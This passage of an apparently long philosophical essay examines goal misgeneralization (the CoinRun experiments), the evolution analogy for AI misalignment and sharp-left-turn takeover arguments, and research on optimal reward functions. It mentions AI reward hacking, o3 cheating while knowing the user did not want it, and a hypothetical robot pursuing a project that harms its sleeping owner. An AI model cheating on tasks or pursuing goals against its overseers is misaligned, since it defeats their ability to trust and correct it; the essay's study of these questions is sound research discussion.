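Cojocariu (2023), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, accepts that training is a kind of selection but asks what it selects for. A frog that snaps at the wrong things goes hungry, so its success depends directly on the world. A language model's success in training depends on whether its text resembles human text or pleases human raters. On this view, the model's connection to the world is borrowed from the raters, because their judgements reflect their own dealings with the world and the model only learns to satisfy those judgements.

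Cojocariu imagines settlers who take a language model to Mars. As their lives change, so does their language. "Outside" soon means a deadly vacuum, and "heavy" changes because gravity is weaker. The model still outputs advice to step outside for some fresh air, and will until developers train it on the settlers' writing.

This example proves less than it seems to. A frog that learned nothing would also keep snapping at small dark things if someone moved it to a place where they were all pellets, because selection shaped it in a different environment. That doesn't show that its snapping never had a purpose of its own.

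The objection about raters is stronger. If raters consistently prefer a confident false answer to a hesitant true one, training preserves whatever produces confidence, even if the developers wanted truth. The model's states then don't have the function of tracking the truth about those questions. But this also shows that the functions training creates aren't simply those the developers wanted. The functions came from the raters' judgements, and the developers can't change what training selected for by changing their minds, whereas the vending machine's owner can change what counts as its error that way. The developers can only retrain the model or put it to a different use.

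### What the coin experiment can and can't settle

In CoinRun, a simple video game, a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past obstacles to a coin. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which introduced the game, says that the goal is to collect the coin, which is the only source of reward. The coin was always at the far right, so a rule that rewarded reaching the coin and a rule that rewarded reaching the right-hand end would have given a successful agent the same reward on every level.

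In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on such levels and then moved the coin. The agent still got past the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end. This is the usual example of inner misalignment in a system whose reward was correct, although calling it that does not require assuming that the agent had an explicit goal.

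The follow-up *CoinRun* (2023) measured how little the coin affected a trained agent's behavior. An agent trained on 100,000 levels got the relocated coin 59.13% of the time. A program that chose at random among three ways of moving right got it 55.50% of the time, by running into it by chance. The trained agent may have scored higher because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it.

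More varied training separates the rule of collecting the coin from the rule of running to the end of the level. According to *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), when researchers placed coins at random in the rightmost fifth of each training level, the agent learned to collect coins anywhere in a level. With even this small change, running to the end no longer always earned the reward.

Suppose the programmers had instead written a rule that rewards reaching the right-hand end. In the original training, it would have given rewards at the same moments as the rule they actually wrote, so with the same random choices it would have produced exactly the same network. Ignoring a relocated coin would then have been right by that rule, but it is wrong by the one they wrote. As in Panama, the same machine with the same insides can be right in one case and wrong in the other.

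But the agent learned the same thing whatever its designers intended. Moving the coin shows that it learned to go right. If the designers had wanted an agent that ran to the end, and had put the coin there only to mark the finish, they would have been pleased with it.

During training, the agent was rewarded for going right only because this led to a coin. By Sober's test for hearts, training therefore selected going right *for* getting coins. When the agent runs past a coin, it fails to do what training selected that behaviour for, as the frog fails to get food from a pellet. We can reach this verdict without asking what the designers wanted, but we have to look at the reward they wrote, because the agent's behaviour in training fits "go right" and "get the coin" equally well.

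### What a designer adds

Nanay notes that a programmer has a plan before there is a program, while natural selection has no plan. Because a designer's purpose comes first, it can apply to situations that haven't happened yet. Alice would have rejected driving over lava even if no robot had ever encountered it. A history of selection includes only what made a difference in the past, so it may not determine a definite purpose for a new situation.

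Designers also have foresight. They can imagine a design, see that it would fail, and abandon it without building it. Dennett thinks this makes them different from natural selection only in degree. Some engineers are "doltish and habit-bound" and find the right solution only if it happens to occur to them, while others are much cleverer, and some have brilliant insights. He is right about how engineers find solutions. But even the dullest engineer *wants* the machine to accept quarters, and natural selection doesn't want anything, which looks like a difference in kind.

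Finally, designers can notice errors and correct them. If fake coins become common, the vending machine's owners will find them in the cash box and can fit a better detector. Natural selection also makes variants that do badly rarer, but only because the others leave more offspring, not because it compares the failed variants with what they were supposed to do.

Calling something wrong doesn't always require these abilities. A heart that can't pump is faulty by the standard of the function it was selected for, even though selection has none of them. If calling an objective wrong means that it doesn't serve someone's purpose, then someone must have that purpose, but they don't need foresight. Alice's reward, for example, was wrong because she didn't foresee the lava.

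A goal can be wrong without anyone noticing. Suppose in 2200 the robot begins a project that will drain the power from its owner's capsule. The new goal is wrong when judged by her purpose, even though she is asleep and may never find out. The purpose doesn't have to be the builder's, since the Pepsi franchise can judge the vending machine by a purpose its makers never considered. The purpose could even be the robot's own. If the robot still wants to protect its owner, it can realise that the project was a mistake and abandon it.

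## Have humans departed from evolution's objective, and would that be a failure?

If the owner of the capsule robot woke up and found it pursuing its own projects, she could complain that it had failed her. Many writers on AI tell a similar story about evolution, although it has nobody in the owner's position. They say that natural selection built humans to spread their genes, that humans took up other projects, and that AI developers should expect something similar from the systems they train.

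Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI, have made the argument for years, most recently in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Hubinger and colleagues used the same comparison, more cautiously, to explain inner misalignment. The reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Over many generations, natural selection favoured whatever raised our ancestors' fitness.
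2. Humans now pursue other things, although they understand fitness and could do much more to raise their own.
3. So a process that selects hard by one criterion can produce minds that pursue something else.
4. Training an AI system resembles natural selection in the respects that matter.
5. So training an AI system on an objective need not produce a system that pursues that objective.

This conclusion is about what can happen, but Yudkowsky expects that it will. Alex Turner, an AI researcher who writes as TurnTrout, quotes him as saying that it is "what happened in the only case we know about" and that there seem to be deep theoretical reasons to expect it again. People often add that evolution failed with humans, but that claim isn't one of the five steps and needs separate support.

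### What people do with their opportunities

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes the comparison in a chapter called "You Don't Get What You Train For", according to AI Frontiers' summary of the book. Soares gave its main example on the podcast Clearer Thinking, saying that our ancestors' liking for sweet and fatty foods led them to eat healthily, given what there was to eat. Then people invented fast food, Oreos and Doritos, and a small difference between what humans pursued and what was good for them became a large one. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, a reply written on the day the book came out, Hanson (2025) takes the point to be that hardly anyone could have foreseen our taste for ice cream and sucralose, or our interest in sex with contraception.

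Contraception is the usual example because it separates what people enjoy from what selection favoured. *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023), a dialogue between Jacob Cannell and the pseudonymous writer TekhneMakre, opens with a passage in which Soares argues that apes ate and had sex out of hunger and pleasure, not because they had reasoned about fitness. When their descendants became able to reason about fitness, he says, they did not adopt it as a goal and instead invented condoms.

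Contraception is weaker evidence than it seems that humans have departed from evolution's objective. Couples who use it to space out their births may raise more children to adulthood than couples who don't, so it can increase fitness. It also isn't especially modern. Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, notes that people have had something like the condom for at least 5,000 years.

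The neglect of sperm donation is harder to explain away. Dynomight points out in *Indirect lessons from human alignment* that anyone who really wanted to leave as many copies of their genes as possible should forget about friends, relationships and jobs and devote themselves to donating sperm or eggs. One Dutch man may have 1,000 biological children from donating sperm. Donating eggs is a medical procedure, but donating sperm takes little effort and doesn't stop a man from raising a family as well. If men wanted fitness for its own sake, they would compete fiercely to donate.

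Most people pursue things other than fitness, but a few do pursue it. Cannell mentions men who go to great trouble to donate sperm for trivial pay, and others who have committed serious crimes to father more children this way. TekhneMakre agrees that these men count as pursuing fitness, or nearly so, as do women who freely choose to have a dozen children. But TekhneMakre thinks there are very few such people.

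Most people want some children, but in *A lot of people want kids*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this differs from wanting to spread one's DNA. They imagine a safe treatment that would leave a child's personality alone but break the link with the parents' DNA. They expect that if it had large benefits, many parents would be thrilled and it would eventually become ubiquitous. Soares made a similar point in *Humans aren’t fitness maximizers* (2022), arguing that you probably wouldn't stop loving your children if they gave up their genomes. On this view, people want families and fun, and spreading DNA was only ever a side effect of getting them.

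Our ancestors wanted food, sex, company and safety, as we do. Saying that humans have "departed" from evolution's objective is slightly misleading because it suggests that our ancestors also wanted fitness, a concept they didn't have, and that we stopped wanting it. People have changed the world in which they act on their wants, and this has changed how reliably those wants lead to descendants.

### A process with no goal

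The most obvious objection to the analogy is that evolution was never trying to do anything. *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, an online essay written partly in reply to the book, starts with this objection but also suggests how to repair the analogy. We can treat fitness as something like a loss function and observe that humans don't want to minimise that loss. Even this description is loose, because selection doesn't generally raise any fixed score. But the argument needs only the facts that some variants left more copies than others and that the people who resulted mostly want something else.

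TekhneMakre reached a similar position in the dialogue with Cannell, after first defending the claim that humans are misaligned with evolution. TekhneMakre came to agree that the claim makes little sense, because evolution has no utility function, meaning a ranking of outcomes by how good they are. Evolution doesn't plan ahead when it produces organisms. TekhneMakre cared more about a less precise idea, that a process can select very hard for one thing and produce an optimiser that tries to do another. For example, TekhneMakre expects that an AI trained to imitate people will be pursuing something other than imitation once it becomes exceptionally good at it. We could check whether that had happened without attributing a goal to the training process.

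The objection shows that humans should not be called "misaligned" with evolution, at least if misalignment means falling short of somebody's aim. It does not count against the claim that humans have diverged from evolution's objective.

### Whether genes needed us to want anything

Another objection is that human desires are the wrong place to look for fitness. Genes spread by building bodies that reproduce, and a body can do this without wanting to, as a dandelion does. On this view, it is no more surprising that humans don't want fitness than that dandelions don't.

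Like the commenter who discussed dragonflies, Cannell thinks that creatures who did want to leave descendants might do worse at it. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, and liking food and sex takes much less energy than working out how each action will affect one's descendants. He accuses Soares of a "naive engineer fallacy", meaning that Soares criticises a detail of a design while ignoring how well the design performs.

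This explains why selection produced creatures with other goals, but it doesn't remove the divergence. It may even support Yudkowsky and Soares. If pursuing rough substitutes for a criterion is often the easiest way to do well by it, then training may also produce AI systems that pursue substitutes.

The explanation helps them less if it depends on something that AI systems don't share. According to a summary of *My objections to “We’re all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, the AI researcher Quintin Pope thinks that humans don't care about fitness because our ancestors had no concept of it. Selection could not attach a reward to a concept they didn't have. A language model, by contrast, has read a great deal about what people value before its developers start to reward it for being helpful, so the reward can act on a concept the model already has. That is a real difference, but having a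 concept isn't the same as caring about it. METR found that o3 cheated and recognised that its cheating was not what the user wanted.

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* also objects to the thought experiment about DNA. Biologists use "gene" both for a stretch of DNA and for a unit of inheritance, meaning whatever passes a trait from parent to offspring. Selection favours the spread of traits through new individuals, not copies of the molecule itself. If it favoured the molecule, animals ought to stuff their cells with spare DNA, which would take almost no resources. They don't, and human red blood cells even get rid of their nuclei. So parents who would accept a replacement for DNA, as long as their children still took after them, are not giving up anything that selection favoured.

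This seems right, and it makes the imagined treatment a poor test. But a sperm donor passes on his traits just as the essay describes, by causing the birth of people who inherit them. Most men still aren't interested in donating, so they aren't pursuing fitness even under the changed definition of "gene".

### Success by numbers

Cannell's main objection is that humans are an enormous evolutionary success. If a typical species of great ape scores 1 for the number of copies of its genes, he puts humans at more than 10,000. He also argues that if intelligence usually made a species lose interest in reproducing, we would expect to find ruins left by intelligent dinosaurs or elephants that died out soon after building cities, and we haven't found any.

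The absence of ruins is weak evidence. As Cannell acknowledges, we could look for them only if our own ancestors had avoided that fate. And as far as anyone knows, no other species has built a city, so we have no other attempts from which to estimate how often they end badly.

The numbers are real, but TekhneMakre denies that they measure what selection favoured, which was breeding more than rivals. A gene that helps its carriers outbreed their rivals can spread while lowering everyone's numbers, as defecting did, even if the species dies out as a result. Another participant in the discussion of Cannell's essay thought this relative measure absurd, because a gene that cut a population from a million to ten would get a perfect score if all ten survivors carried it. TekhneMakre's side accepted that result, and one of them asked by what standard it was a failure.

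That question applies to both sides. Humanity's mean relative fitness is always 1, so humanity as a whole can't succeed or fail on that measure, and Cannell has to count people instead. TekhneMakre compares how many descendants individuals leave with how many they could leave if they tried. There are vastly more humans than gorillas, yet most humans leave far fewer descendants than they could. Evolution has no intentions that could settle which measure is right. Cannell calls the choice a nitpick because humans do well on any reasonable measure, but TekhneMakre's seems reasonable enough, and humans do badly on it.

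TekhneMakre also thinks the size of the population shows little about what people want. People developed farming and medicine for their own reasons, and these developments allowed more people to live. To find out whether people care about descendants, we should look at what they do when they can choose. Cannell replies that it would be circular to count humanity's future extinction as evidence, since whether AI will kill everyone is the point in dispute. He is right, but the low demand for sperm donation is evidence from the present.

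His own conclusion about AI is limited. He thinks a large population can remain aligned overall even if almost every individual in it isn't, because their differences tend to cancel out. He compares a single AI that took over the world to one medieval person who gained magical powers. He gives a 50% to 90% probability that the resulting world would still score reasonably well on fitness, and calls the remaining risk high.

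### Scoring what people do want

Perhaps we should measure people against the simpler goals that led to fitness, rather than against fitness itself. Dynomight took seven goals that psychologists had compiled with reproduction in mind and scored each from 0 (modern people disregard it) to 10 (they pursue it as strongly as their ancestors did). Status got 10, immediate needs such as food and warmth 9.5, self-protection 9, finding a mate 8, keeping one 8, parenting 7, and having friends and family 6, for an average of 8.2.

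Dynomight says the seven scores are made up, so their mean is also a guess. The choice of goals is a bigger problem than the scores. Modern people are extremely good at watching short videos on their phones, but this doesn't show that it is easy to align people with that goal, because we would be choosing the goal after seeing what people do. Dynomight considers avoiding starvation a fairer test, since it contributed to reproduction long before anyone began measuring people's success at it.

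The restriction helps, though perhaps not enough. Psychologists make such lists by studying the goals people have, so a goal that people had dropped entirely would be unlikely to appear. A high average was therefore likely from the start. It is some evidence that old drives survive in new surroundings, but not much evidence that evolution could have given humans an arbitrary drive.

Dynomight sees two ways to read the result. The first is that humans still pursue the sub-goals fairly well, and the problem was the division of fitness into those particular sub-goals, none of which includes an interest in donating sperm. The second is that little went wrong, since people invented reliable birth control and still had children, sometimes through difficult fertility treatment. Dynomight leans towards the first reading but calls both defensible, and adds that culture is partly why people still have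 children, because parents who want grandchildren raise their children to want families.

### Learning within a lifetime

Pope and Turner object to using evolution as the example. They argue that natural selection shaped people's goals only indirectly, by shaping a brain that can learn and the innate reward signals that guide its learning. Each person's goals then grew out of that person's experience. To learn how training will affect an AI's goals, they argue, we should study how a person's rewards affect that person's goals.

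Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) makes a rough comparison between evolution and learning within a lifetime. ("Sharp left turn" is Soares's name for a point at which an AI's abilities leap ahead and its good behaviour doesn't keep up.) If a brain makes only two small adjustments a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in the twenty years of a generation. Selection makes one adjustment to the genome in that time, and everything the brain learned is lost at death unless it has passed to others through culture. Developers training a language model adjust the network itself at every step and keep it, rather than running a billion steps of learning, deleting the result, and slightly altering the code for the next attempt.

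Pope also disputes that people today are like a trained system in an unfamiliar setting. The CoinRun agent finished its training and was then tested on levels with the coin in a new place. A woman who takes the pill has been learning in the modern world since she was born; she didn't grow up on the savannah and then move to a city. In Pope's terms, ancestral and modern people are the results of two different training runs.

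Turner also disputes Yudkowsky's claim that evolution is the only case we know about. People commonly end up with values that differ from their own reward signals. Turner regards this as the same general kind of mismatch, and it has happened billions of times. He grants that brains differ from AI systems in many ways, but argues that evolution differs from AI systems even more in nearly every respect.

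Human lifetimes are better evidence than evolution about how learning from rewards shapes goals. They provide less evidence than you might expect from billions of people, because almost all those people had very similar reward signals, produced by the same evolutionary history. Pope accepts that these lifetimes cover only a small part of what is possible. Developers also have to choose an AI's reward function, and studying how children learn from the rewards they happen to have won't show whether a developer has chosen well. Evolution may be relevant to that question, in a different role.

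### Training algorithm or programmer?

Yudkowsky and Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies how AI might learn as brains do, disagreed about this role in an online exchange about rats. Rats that are short of salt look for it, even if they have never been short of it before. Byrnes had written that the genome was "trying" to install this goal in the rat's brain, and that it had worked. Yudkowsky called this technically false. He said selection trained rats on fitness alone, and they ended up with a mass of complicated machinery and no concept of fitness. He added that the result looks simple and natural to us because we have similar machinery, but that it was bizarre from the standpoint of "natural-selection-the-programmer".

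Byrnes answered that he and Yudkowsky were using different analogies. Yudkowsky compared evolution to the algorithm that trains a neural network, and the whole brain to the network. Byrnes compared the learning part of the brain to the network, and the genes to a programmer who writes the code that steers it. The mismatch is therefore between different things in each analogy.

| | Evolution as training algorithm | Evolution as programmer |
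|---|---|---|
| The objective function | Fitness | Innate reward signals, such as pain and sweetness |
| What does the training | Selection over generations | Learning within a lifetime |
| The trained system | The brain as evolution built it | The adult, after years of learning |
| If people don't pursue fitness | Inner misalignment: the system's goal differs from the objective | Outer misalignment: the objective differs from what the programmer wanted |

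The left-hand column needs no designer if we let a selection criterion stand in for the training objective, but the right-hand column needs a programmer with wishes. Yudkowsky's phrase mixes the two. His argument treats selection as an algorithm, but he describes it as a programmer to convey how strange its results are, because an algorithm has no standpoint from which they could seem bizarre. He had done something similar in an early essay, *Thou Art Godshatter*, where he imagines an "Evolution Fairy" who cares only about the number of copies of a gene, and asks why she didn't make creatures who care about that too.

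In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), Byrnes prefers to compare the genome to the code that sets up a training run, and a person's life to the run itself. Evolution is then at most like an automated search over a few settings. That leaves nobody in the programmer's position, so he invents a demigod called Ev to fill that role. A hundred thousand years ago, she wants each human to have about as high a fitness as possible, given what everyone else is doing. She designs a brain that learns, and adds an aversion to injury and a taste for sugar when hungry. She tests a few groups in Africa, where all goes well, then leaves and comes back in 2025.

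Byrnes thinks that if evolution were a designer, it would be astonished by modern humans. Some worry about the position of Jupiter, and some explore imaginary landscapes without leaving the house. Some dislike parts of their design and change them, using Ozempic to suppress the hunger evolution gave them and hormones to prevent pregnancy. Byrnes also thinks that the people who build a highly capable AI may be similarly astonished by what it comes to want, because it will keep inventing options that they never considered when they wrote its rewards.

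Whether Ev, the imagined designer of humans, would be disappointed depends on the goal we give her. Suppose doctors replace everyone's DNA with a more durable molecule that does the same job. Ev would be content if she wanted fitness in terms of any such molecule, but she would see the change as a catastrophe if she wanted it in terms of DNA in particular. Byrnes calls these "very stupid questions" because Ev is fictional and we can choose her goal freely, since any of these goals would have led her to design the same ancient humans.

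There is usually a fact about what Alice wanted when she left lava out of her reward, because Alice is a person and we can ask her. Ev never existed, and the history of human evolution fits many possible Evs equally well. From that history we can learn that people now behave in ways that would once have been hard to predict, but not whether Ev would have wanted this.

### Divergence and failure

The claim that people mostly don't pursue what selection favoured is descriptive. We can check it by finding out how variants spread in the past and what people do now, without referring to a designer. To call the divergence a failure, we also need a standard. Evolution doesn't want anything, so we can't use the natural standard, that it wanted us to do otherwise.

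Other standards are available, but they don't make the divergence a failure, and by the standard of people's own interests it looks like good luck. Dynomight thinks a world in which everyone devoted every day to maximising their descendants sounds grim, and TekhneMakre is revolted by the idea of a humanity made up entirely of copies of TekhneMakre. The full title of the *Inner alignment failure* discussion credits such failure, alone among known processes, with having produced human values. Anyone who values friendship or music for its own sake has reason to be glad that our ancestors didn't value fitness instead.

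Evolution has no wants or interests by which to judge a failure, but people do, and an AI system can fail by the standard of what its developers want or of the public interests it might damage. The argument can seem to carry over so easily because, when we hear that evolution failed, we imagine ourselves in its place and use our own wishes as the missing standard.

But the developers' standard is different from the training objective, and a system can diverge from one without diverging from the other. The office robot that was rewarded for each item but happened to pursue clear floors had diverged from its objective, just as humans diverged from fitness, and its team should be pleased. Turner gives a related example of a trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs and starts by giving it treats for lifting its front paws. The trainer doesn't want the dog to value lifting its paws. Turner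 compares a loss function to a chisel, which is judged by what one can make with it, and thinks it's a mistake to treat a loss function as a statement of what one wants.

Even if a system may not pursue its objective, concluding that this would be bad requires a further premise, that what it pursues instead will conflict with what people want. Human evolution can't establish that premise, because it is a case of divergence from a criterion, not from a designer's wishes. Yudkowsky and Soares have other reasons for the premise. One participant in the *Inner alignment failure* discussion argues that similar selection pressures could have produced many different sets of values, all about equally good for fitness, and that a world arranged to suit one set might be worth very little by another. Soares argues that a small mismatch tends to grow once a system starts to optimise, because the best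 outcomes for two slightly different goals can lie far apart. These reasons may be good, but they don't depend on the example of humans using condoms.

### How far one case can support a prediction

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* concedes that evolution supports a weak conclusion, that something selected by a criterion may have goals other than satisfying it. Humans are a good example, which is enough to show that this is possible, but a single example is a poor basis for saying how likely it is.

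Some invented numbers show how weak the evidence from humans is. Suppose we think two hypotheses about minds produced by a strong selection process are equally likely. Under the first, 90% of them pursue something other than the criterion, and under the second, 50% do. Learning that humans do raises the probability of the first to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5), or about 64%. Ten independent cases like ours would raise it to more than 99%, but we have only one. This calculation also depends on evolution and AI training belonging in the same class, which Pope and Turner deny. Any doubt about that brings the figure back towards 50%.

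Pope thinks human evolution is almost no evidence about AI. He argues that if we know why humans diverged from fitness, and that cause is absent from AI training, we can't learn anything about AI from evolution. He compares this to a company whose cars sometimes explode because it fitted landmines as hubcaps. Other carmakers know the cause and can leave out the landmines, so they needn't worry that their own cars share a general tendency to explode. The conditional is hard to fault, but it is less certain that we know the cause. Pope stresses the billions of steps of learning between one generation and the next, while Soares thinks a much more general fact about optimisation is responsible.

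Byrnes takes a position between them. He agrees with Pope that evolution differs too much from AI training to teach detailed lessons about it, but he worries about a feature of human history that has little to do with selection. People kept making discoveries that gave them new options, so their drives operated in circumstances ever further from those in which they had worked well. An AI that could make discoveries on its own might go through something similar. However, developers can watch their systems, test them and intervene, whereas Ev stayed away for a hundred thousand years. Byrnes thinks this makes a considerable difference if developers actually do it, but he doubts that they will always be able to keep up.

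His worry extends to humans. He says he is "radically uncertain" about what future humans will be like, despite his familiarity with people. Hanson's title asks whether, on Yudkowsky and Soares's reasoning, all value dies if *anything* changes. If knowing how a mind came about tells us little about what it will want in new circumstances, that should apply to our great-grandchildren as well as to AI. The argument would then need to show why an AI's values are likely to drift further, faster or in a worse direction than human values.

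Researchers also have better evidence than they did twenty years ago, when the comparison with evolution may have been a reasonable place to start. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* compares relying on evolution now to estimating the casualties of a particular war from the average for all wars, when reports from the war itself are available. Researchers can now train a system, change its surroundings and see what it does, as Langosco and colleagues did by moving the coin, and they can vary the training to find out what makes the difference. The CoinRun result already establishes the weak conclusion, in a case where the objective was written down and the cause is known. But the system was small and could not have understood its objective, and Yudkowsky and Soares are mainly concerned about systems that could. Humans are still instructive on that point, because they came to understand what selection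 had favoured and mostly carried on as before.

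## How can a reward function be better or worse when only survival keeps score?

Our ancestors had no concept of fitness, but wanting food, sex and company led them to leave descendants. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) turned this kind of observation into a way to compare reward functions. They give a simulated agent one reward function after another, let it live and learn in a range of environments, and record its fitness with each. Fitness here is an outer score that the agent doesn't need to know about. One reward function is better than another if the agent that learns from it gets a higher outer score on average, even if what it rewards looks nothing like that score.

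### A creature that looks one day ahead

Suppose a creature lives for three days and each day either eats or rests. If it eats on at least two days, it has two offspring at the end of the third. Otherwise it has none. It understands how breeding works, but each morning it considers only the reward it could get by that evening.

The creature has more offspring, and so does better by the outer score, when it is rewarded for eating rather than for having offspring. If only offspring are rewarded, nothing it does on the first two days can bring a reward by the evening, so it acts at random on those days. A quarter of the time it reaches the third day without having eaten, and it is then too late to breed. Otherwise it has eaten once or twice, and on the third day it eats if it still needs to. It therefore breeds three times out of four and averages 1.5 offspring. If every meal is rewarded instead,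 it eats every day and always has two offspring.

Now suppose the food changes, so that a third meal makes the creature infertile. With the meal reward, it still eats every day and has no offspring. With the offspring reward, it still averages 1.5 offspring, because if it has already eaten twice by the third day, it knows not to eat again. The meal reward used to be the better of the two and is now the worse, though only the food has changed.

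The result also depends on the creature. If it looked three days ahead, it would have two offspring under the offspring reward, whichever kind of food it lived on. The meal reward couldn't improve on that, and would still leave the creature with no offspring where the food was harmful.

If the food is harmful only in some places, the ranking depends on q, the share of places where it is harmful. With the meal reward, the short-sighted creature averages 2 × (1 − q) offspring, which beats 1.5 only if q is less than a quarter. Another candidate does better than both by rewarding the first two meals and slightly penalising a third, much as food appeals less to an animal that is full. With this reward, the creature has two offspring everywhere.

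### The formula

Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, the 2010 successor to the first paper, define the best reward function for an agent. With slightly simpler notation, their definition is

r* = arg max over r ∈ R of E[ F(h) ], where M ∼ P and h ∼ ⟨A(r), M⟩

R is the set of candidate reward functions, such as the three for the creature. M is an environment, and P is the probability of each one, which in the example depends on how common harmful food is. A is the agent, including its senses, how it learns and how long it lives, and A(r) is that agent with the reward function r. The history h is everything the agent observes and does during its lifetime in M. F gives the fitness of that history, here the number of offspring, and E averages the fitness over environments and over chance within each one. "Arg max" means the candidate with the highest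 average.

The set R must include a fitness-based reward, one whose total over the agent's lifetime equals the agent's fitness, such as one point for each birth. By definition, then, the best reward function in R does at least as well on average as rewarding fitness directly. Only experiments can show whether some other reward does better in a given case, and what it rewards.

In the formula, the agent searches for good behaviour during its life, while an outer search compares reward functions across many lives. Singh and colleagues don't assume that the outer search works like any particular evolutionary process or finds the best possible reward function. Their argument requires only that some reward functions have an advantage over others, so it can hold even though selection often fails to maximise fitness.

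### Rewards for water, boxes and novelty

In the first experiment in "Where Do Rewards Come From?", an agent lives on a grid of 36 squares with food in one corner and water in another. Which corners these are differs between environments. The agent's fitness rises by one for every step it isn't hungry. Water adds nothing to fitness, but the agent can't eat while it is thirsty, and after a drink it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again at each step.

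Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned values between −1 and 1 to the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Each life lasted 75,000 steps. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one penalised a hungry agent for being thirsty as well. The best penalty was only 0.04. Some reward functions rewarded avoiding thirst so strongly that the agent ate too seldom. The reward for avoiding thirst was useful in all the environments, and the agent learned for itself which corners to visit in its own environment.

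In another experiment, an agent could find food in two boxes, but the food escaped unless the agent ate it immediately after opening the box. In one version, the boxes were empty for the first half of the agent's 20,000-step life. The best of 54,000 reward functions gave a hungry agent −0.01 when a box had just opened and −0.05 otherwise, so opening a box was better than not opening one, even if it was empty. The agent spent half its life opening empty boxes, which looks like play, and was ready when the food arrived. An agent with the best fitness-based reward only then began to learn that boxes lead to food.

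In the successor paper, Singh and colleagues also put an agent in a small maze with three corridors and a worm at the end of one. Whenever the agent ate the worm, a new one appeared at the end of another corridor, and the agent couldn't see it without going there. An agent rewarded only for eating ate an average of 1.1 worms in 10,000 steps, while one that moved at random ate 60.5. With the best reward function they found, the agent ate 408.7. That function weighted eating at 0.147 and doing something the agent hadn't done recently in the same place at 0.989.

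The agent did so badly with the eating reward because it planned as if its current observation included everything relevant. It expected food where it had found food before, and got stuck. The novelty reward kept it moving through the corridors. This reward differs from what engineers call a shaping reward, which speeds up learning without changing which behaviour is best under the original reward. The novelty reward had to change the agent's behaviour, because the agent's best plan for getting the eating reward was a bad one.

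Singh and colleagues designed these worlds to illustrate their idea. They set the chance of an open box closing so that running between the two boxes would work better than waiting at one, and they used eating as a stand-in for reproduction. The experiments show that an agent can get a higher outer score by learning from a reward other than that score, but they don't show how often this happens in nature.

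### Why the learner's limits matter

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, apply the same idea to engineering, with the designer's goal as the outer score. They argue that giving an agent a goal different from the designer's own helps when the agent is limited in some way.

In one experiment, the agent could see the worm but could plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. Reaching the worm never took a plan of more than eight steps. Sorg and colleagues looked for the best reward at each planning depth from zero to nine. At zero, the agent acted at random whatever the reward, and from eight upwards, a reward for worms alone was optimal. A different reward helped only at depths in between, sometimes at least as much as planning two steps further. The creature that looks one day ahead also plans a little but not enough.

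In the maze with the hidden worm, they also tested an agent that could remember which corridors it had checked. It ate 0.115 worms per step. The agent without this memory ate 0.075 with the best reward, or about 65% as many. With a reward for worms alone, that agent would have eaten fewer than two worms in 200,000 steps. A well-chosen reward therefore made up for much, but not all, of the missing memory.

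The economists Samuelson and Swinkels, whom Singh and colleagues quote, reached a similar conclusion about people. If we fully understood how the world works, we would have more descendants by wanting only that than by also caring about food and sex for their own sake. Since we don't, caring about food and sex too can leave us with more descendants.

This seems to conflict with a rule in Sutton and Barto's standard reinforcement learning textbook that a reward should communicate what you want a robot to achieve, not how to achieve it. Singh and colleagues think the rule is still good advice for people who write rewards by hand, because agents often learn to collect rewards for a sub-goal without reaching the real goal, as the boat-racing program did. Their method is less exposed to this problem because it tests each candidate reward against the outer score. A designer who wanted worms would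 be right to reward this agent mostly for novelty, although novelty isn't what she wants.

A reward optimised for one environment can also work well in another. Sorg and colleagues built a maze with a dark room in which the agent couldn't tell where it was, and another with a large fan that blew it backwards. In both, the best reward penalised the agent for going where its predictions kept failing, so it learned to avoid those places. In the windy maze, agents averaged 0.078 worms per step with the reward optimised for the dark room, 0.081 with the reward optimised for the windy maze, and 0.034 with a reward for worms alone. The dark-room reward probably transferred so well because both mazes exposed a fault in the agent's predictions.

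### When no one ranks the reward functions

In these experiments, researchers wrote down a fitness function and used it to rank the candidates, which doesn't happen in nature. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (Kanagawa and Doya, 2024) instead simulates a population in which agents inherit reward functions, and those that keep up their energy live longer and have more children. *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (Kanagawa and Doya, 2025) adds predators.

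Each animal's reward in the later simulation is a weighted sum of how much it eats, how much it moves, and how close it is to the nearest prey and the nearest predator. Its offspring inherit the weights with small random changes, but none of its learned behaviour. An animal dies if it runs out of energy, and it is more likely to reproduce if it has plenty. Kanagawa and Doya chose these rules, but the program never scores the reward functions against each other, and some become more common as animals reproduce and die.

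Prey often evolved a negative weight for being close to predators, which works like fear. But in two of the five runs under the standard conditions, most prey evolved an attraction to predators, along with a strong attraction to one another. In another run, both types coexisted for millions of steps. One type kept to larger groups. The other was more solitary, turned away from predators more sharply, and eventually became more numerous.

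Kanagawa and Doya also replaced the predators with stationary pits that drained 10 units of energy from an animal that fell in. In all five runs they report, the animals evolved an attraction to the pits. They suspect this happened because food tended to collect around the pits and a well-fed animal could survive several falls. Animals attracted to the pits seem to have left more offspring in this environment than animals that avoided them, though the attraction might look like a defect to someone who saw only the many deaths near the pits.

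The formula treats the probabilities of different environments as fixed, but these probabilities change in the simulations because a prey animal's environment includes predators whose rewards are evolving too. In one run, large-mouthed predators had evolved strong rewards for eating and for approaching prey. The prey population crashed and the predators died out. As in the prisoner's dilemma, how well a reward function does depends on which other reward functions are common at the time.

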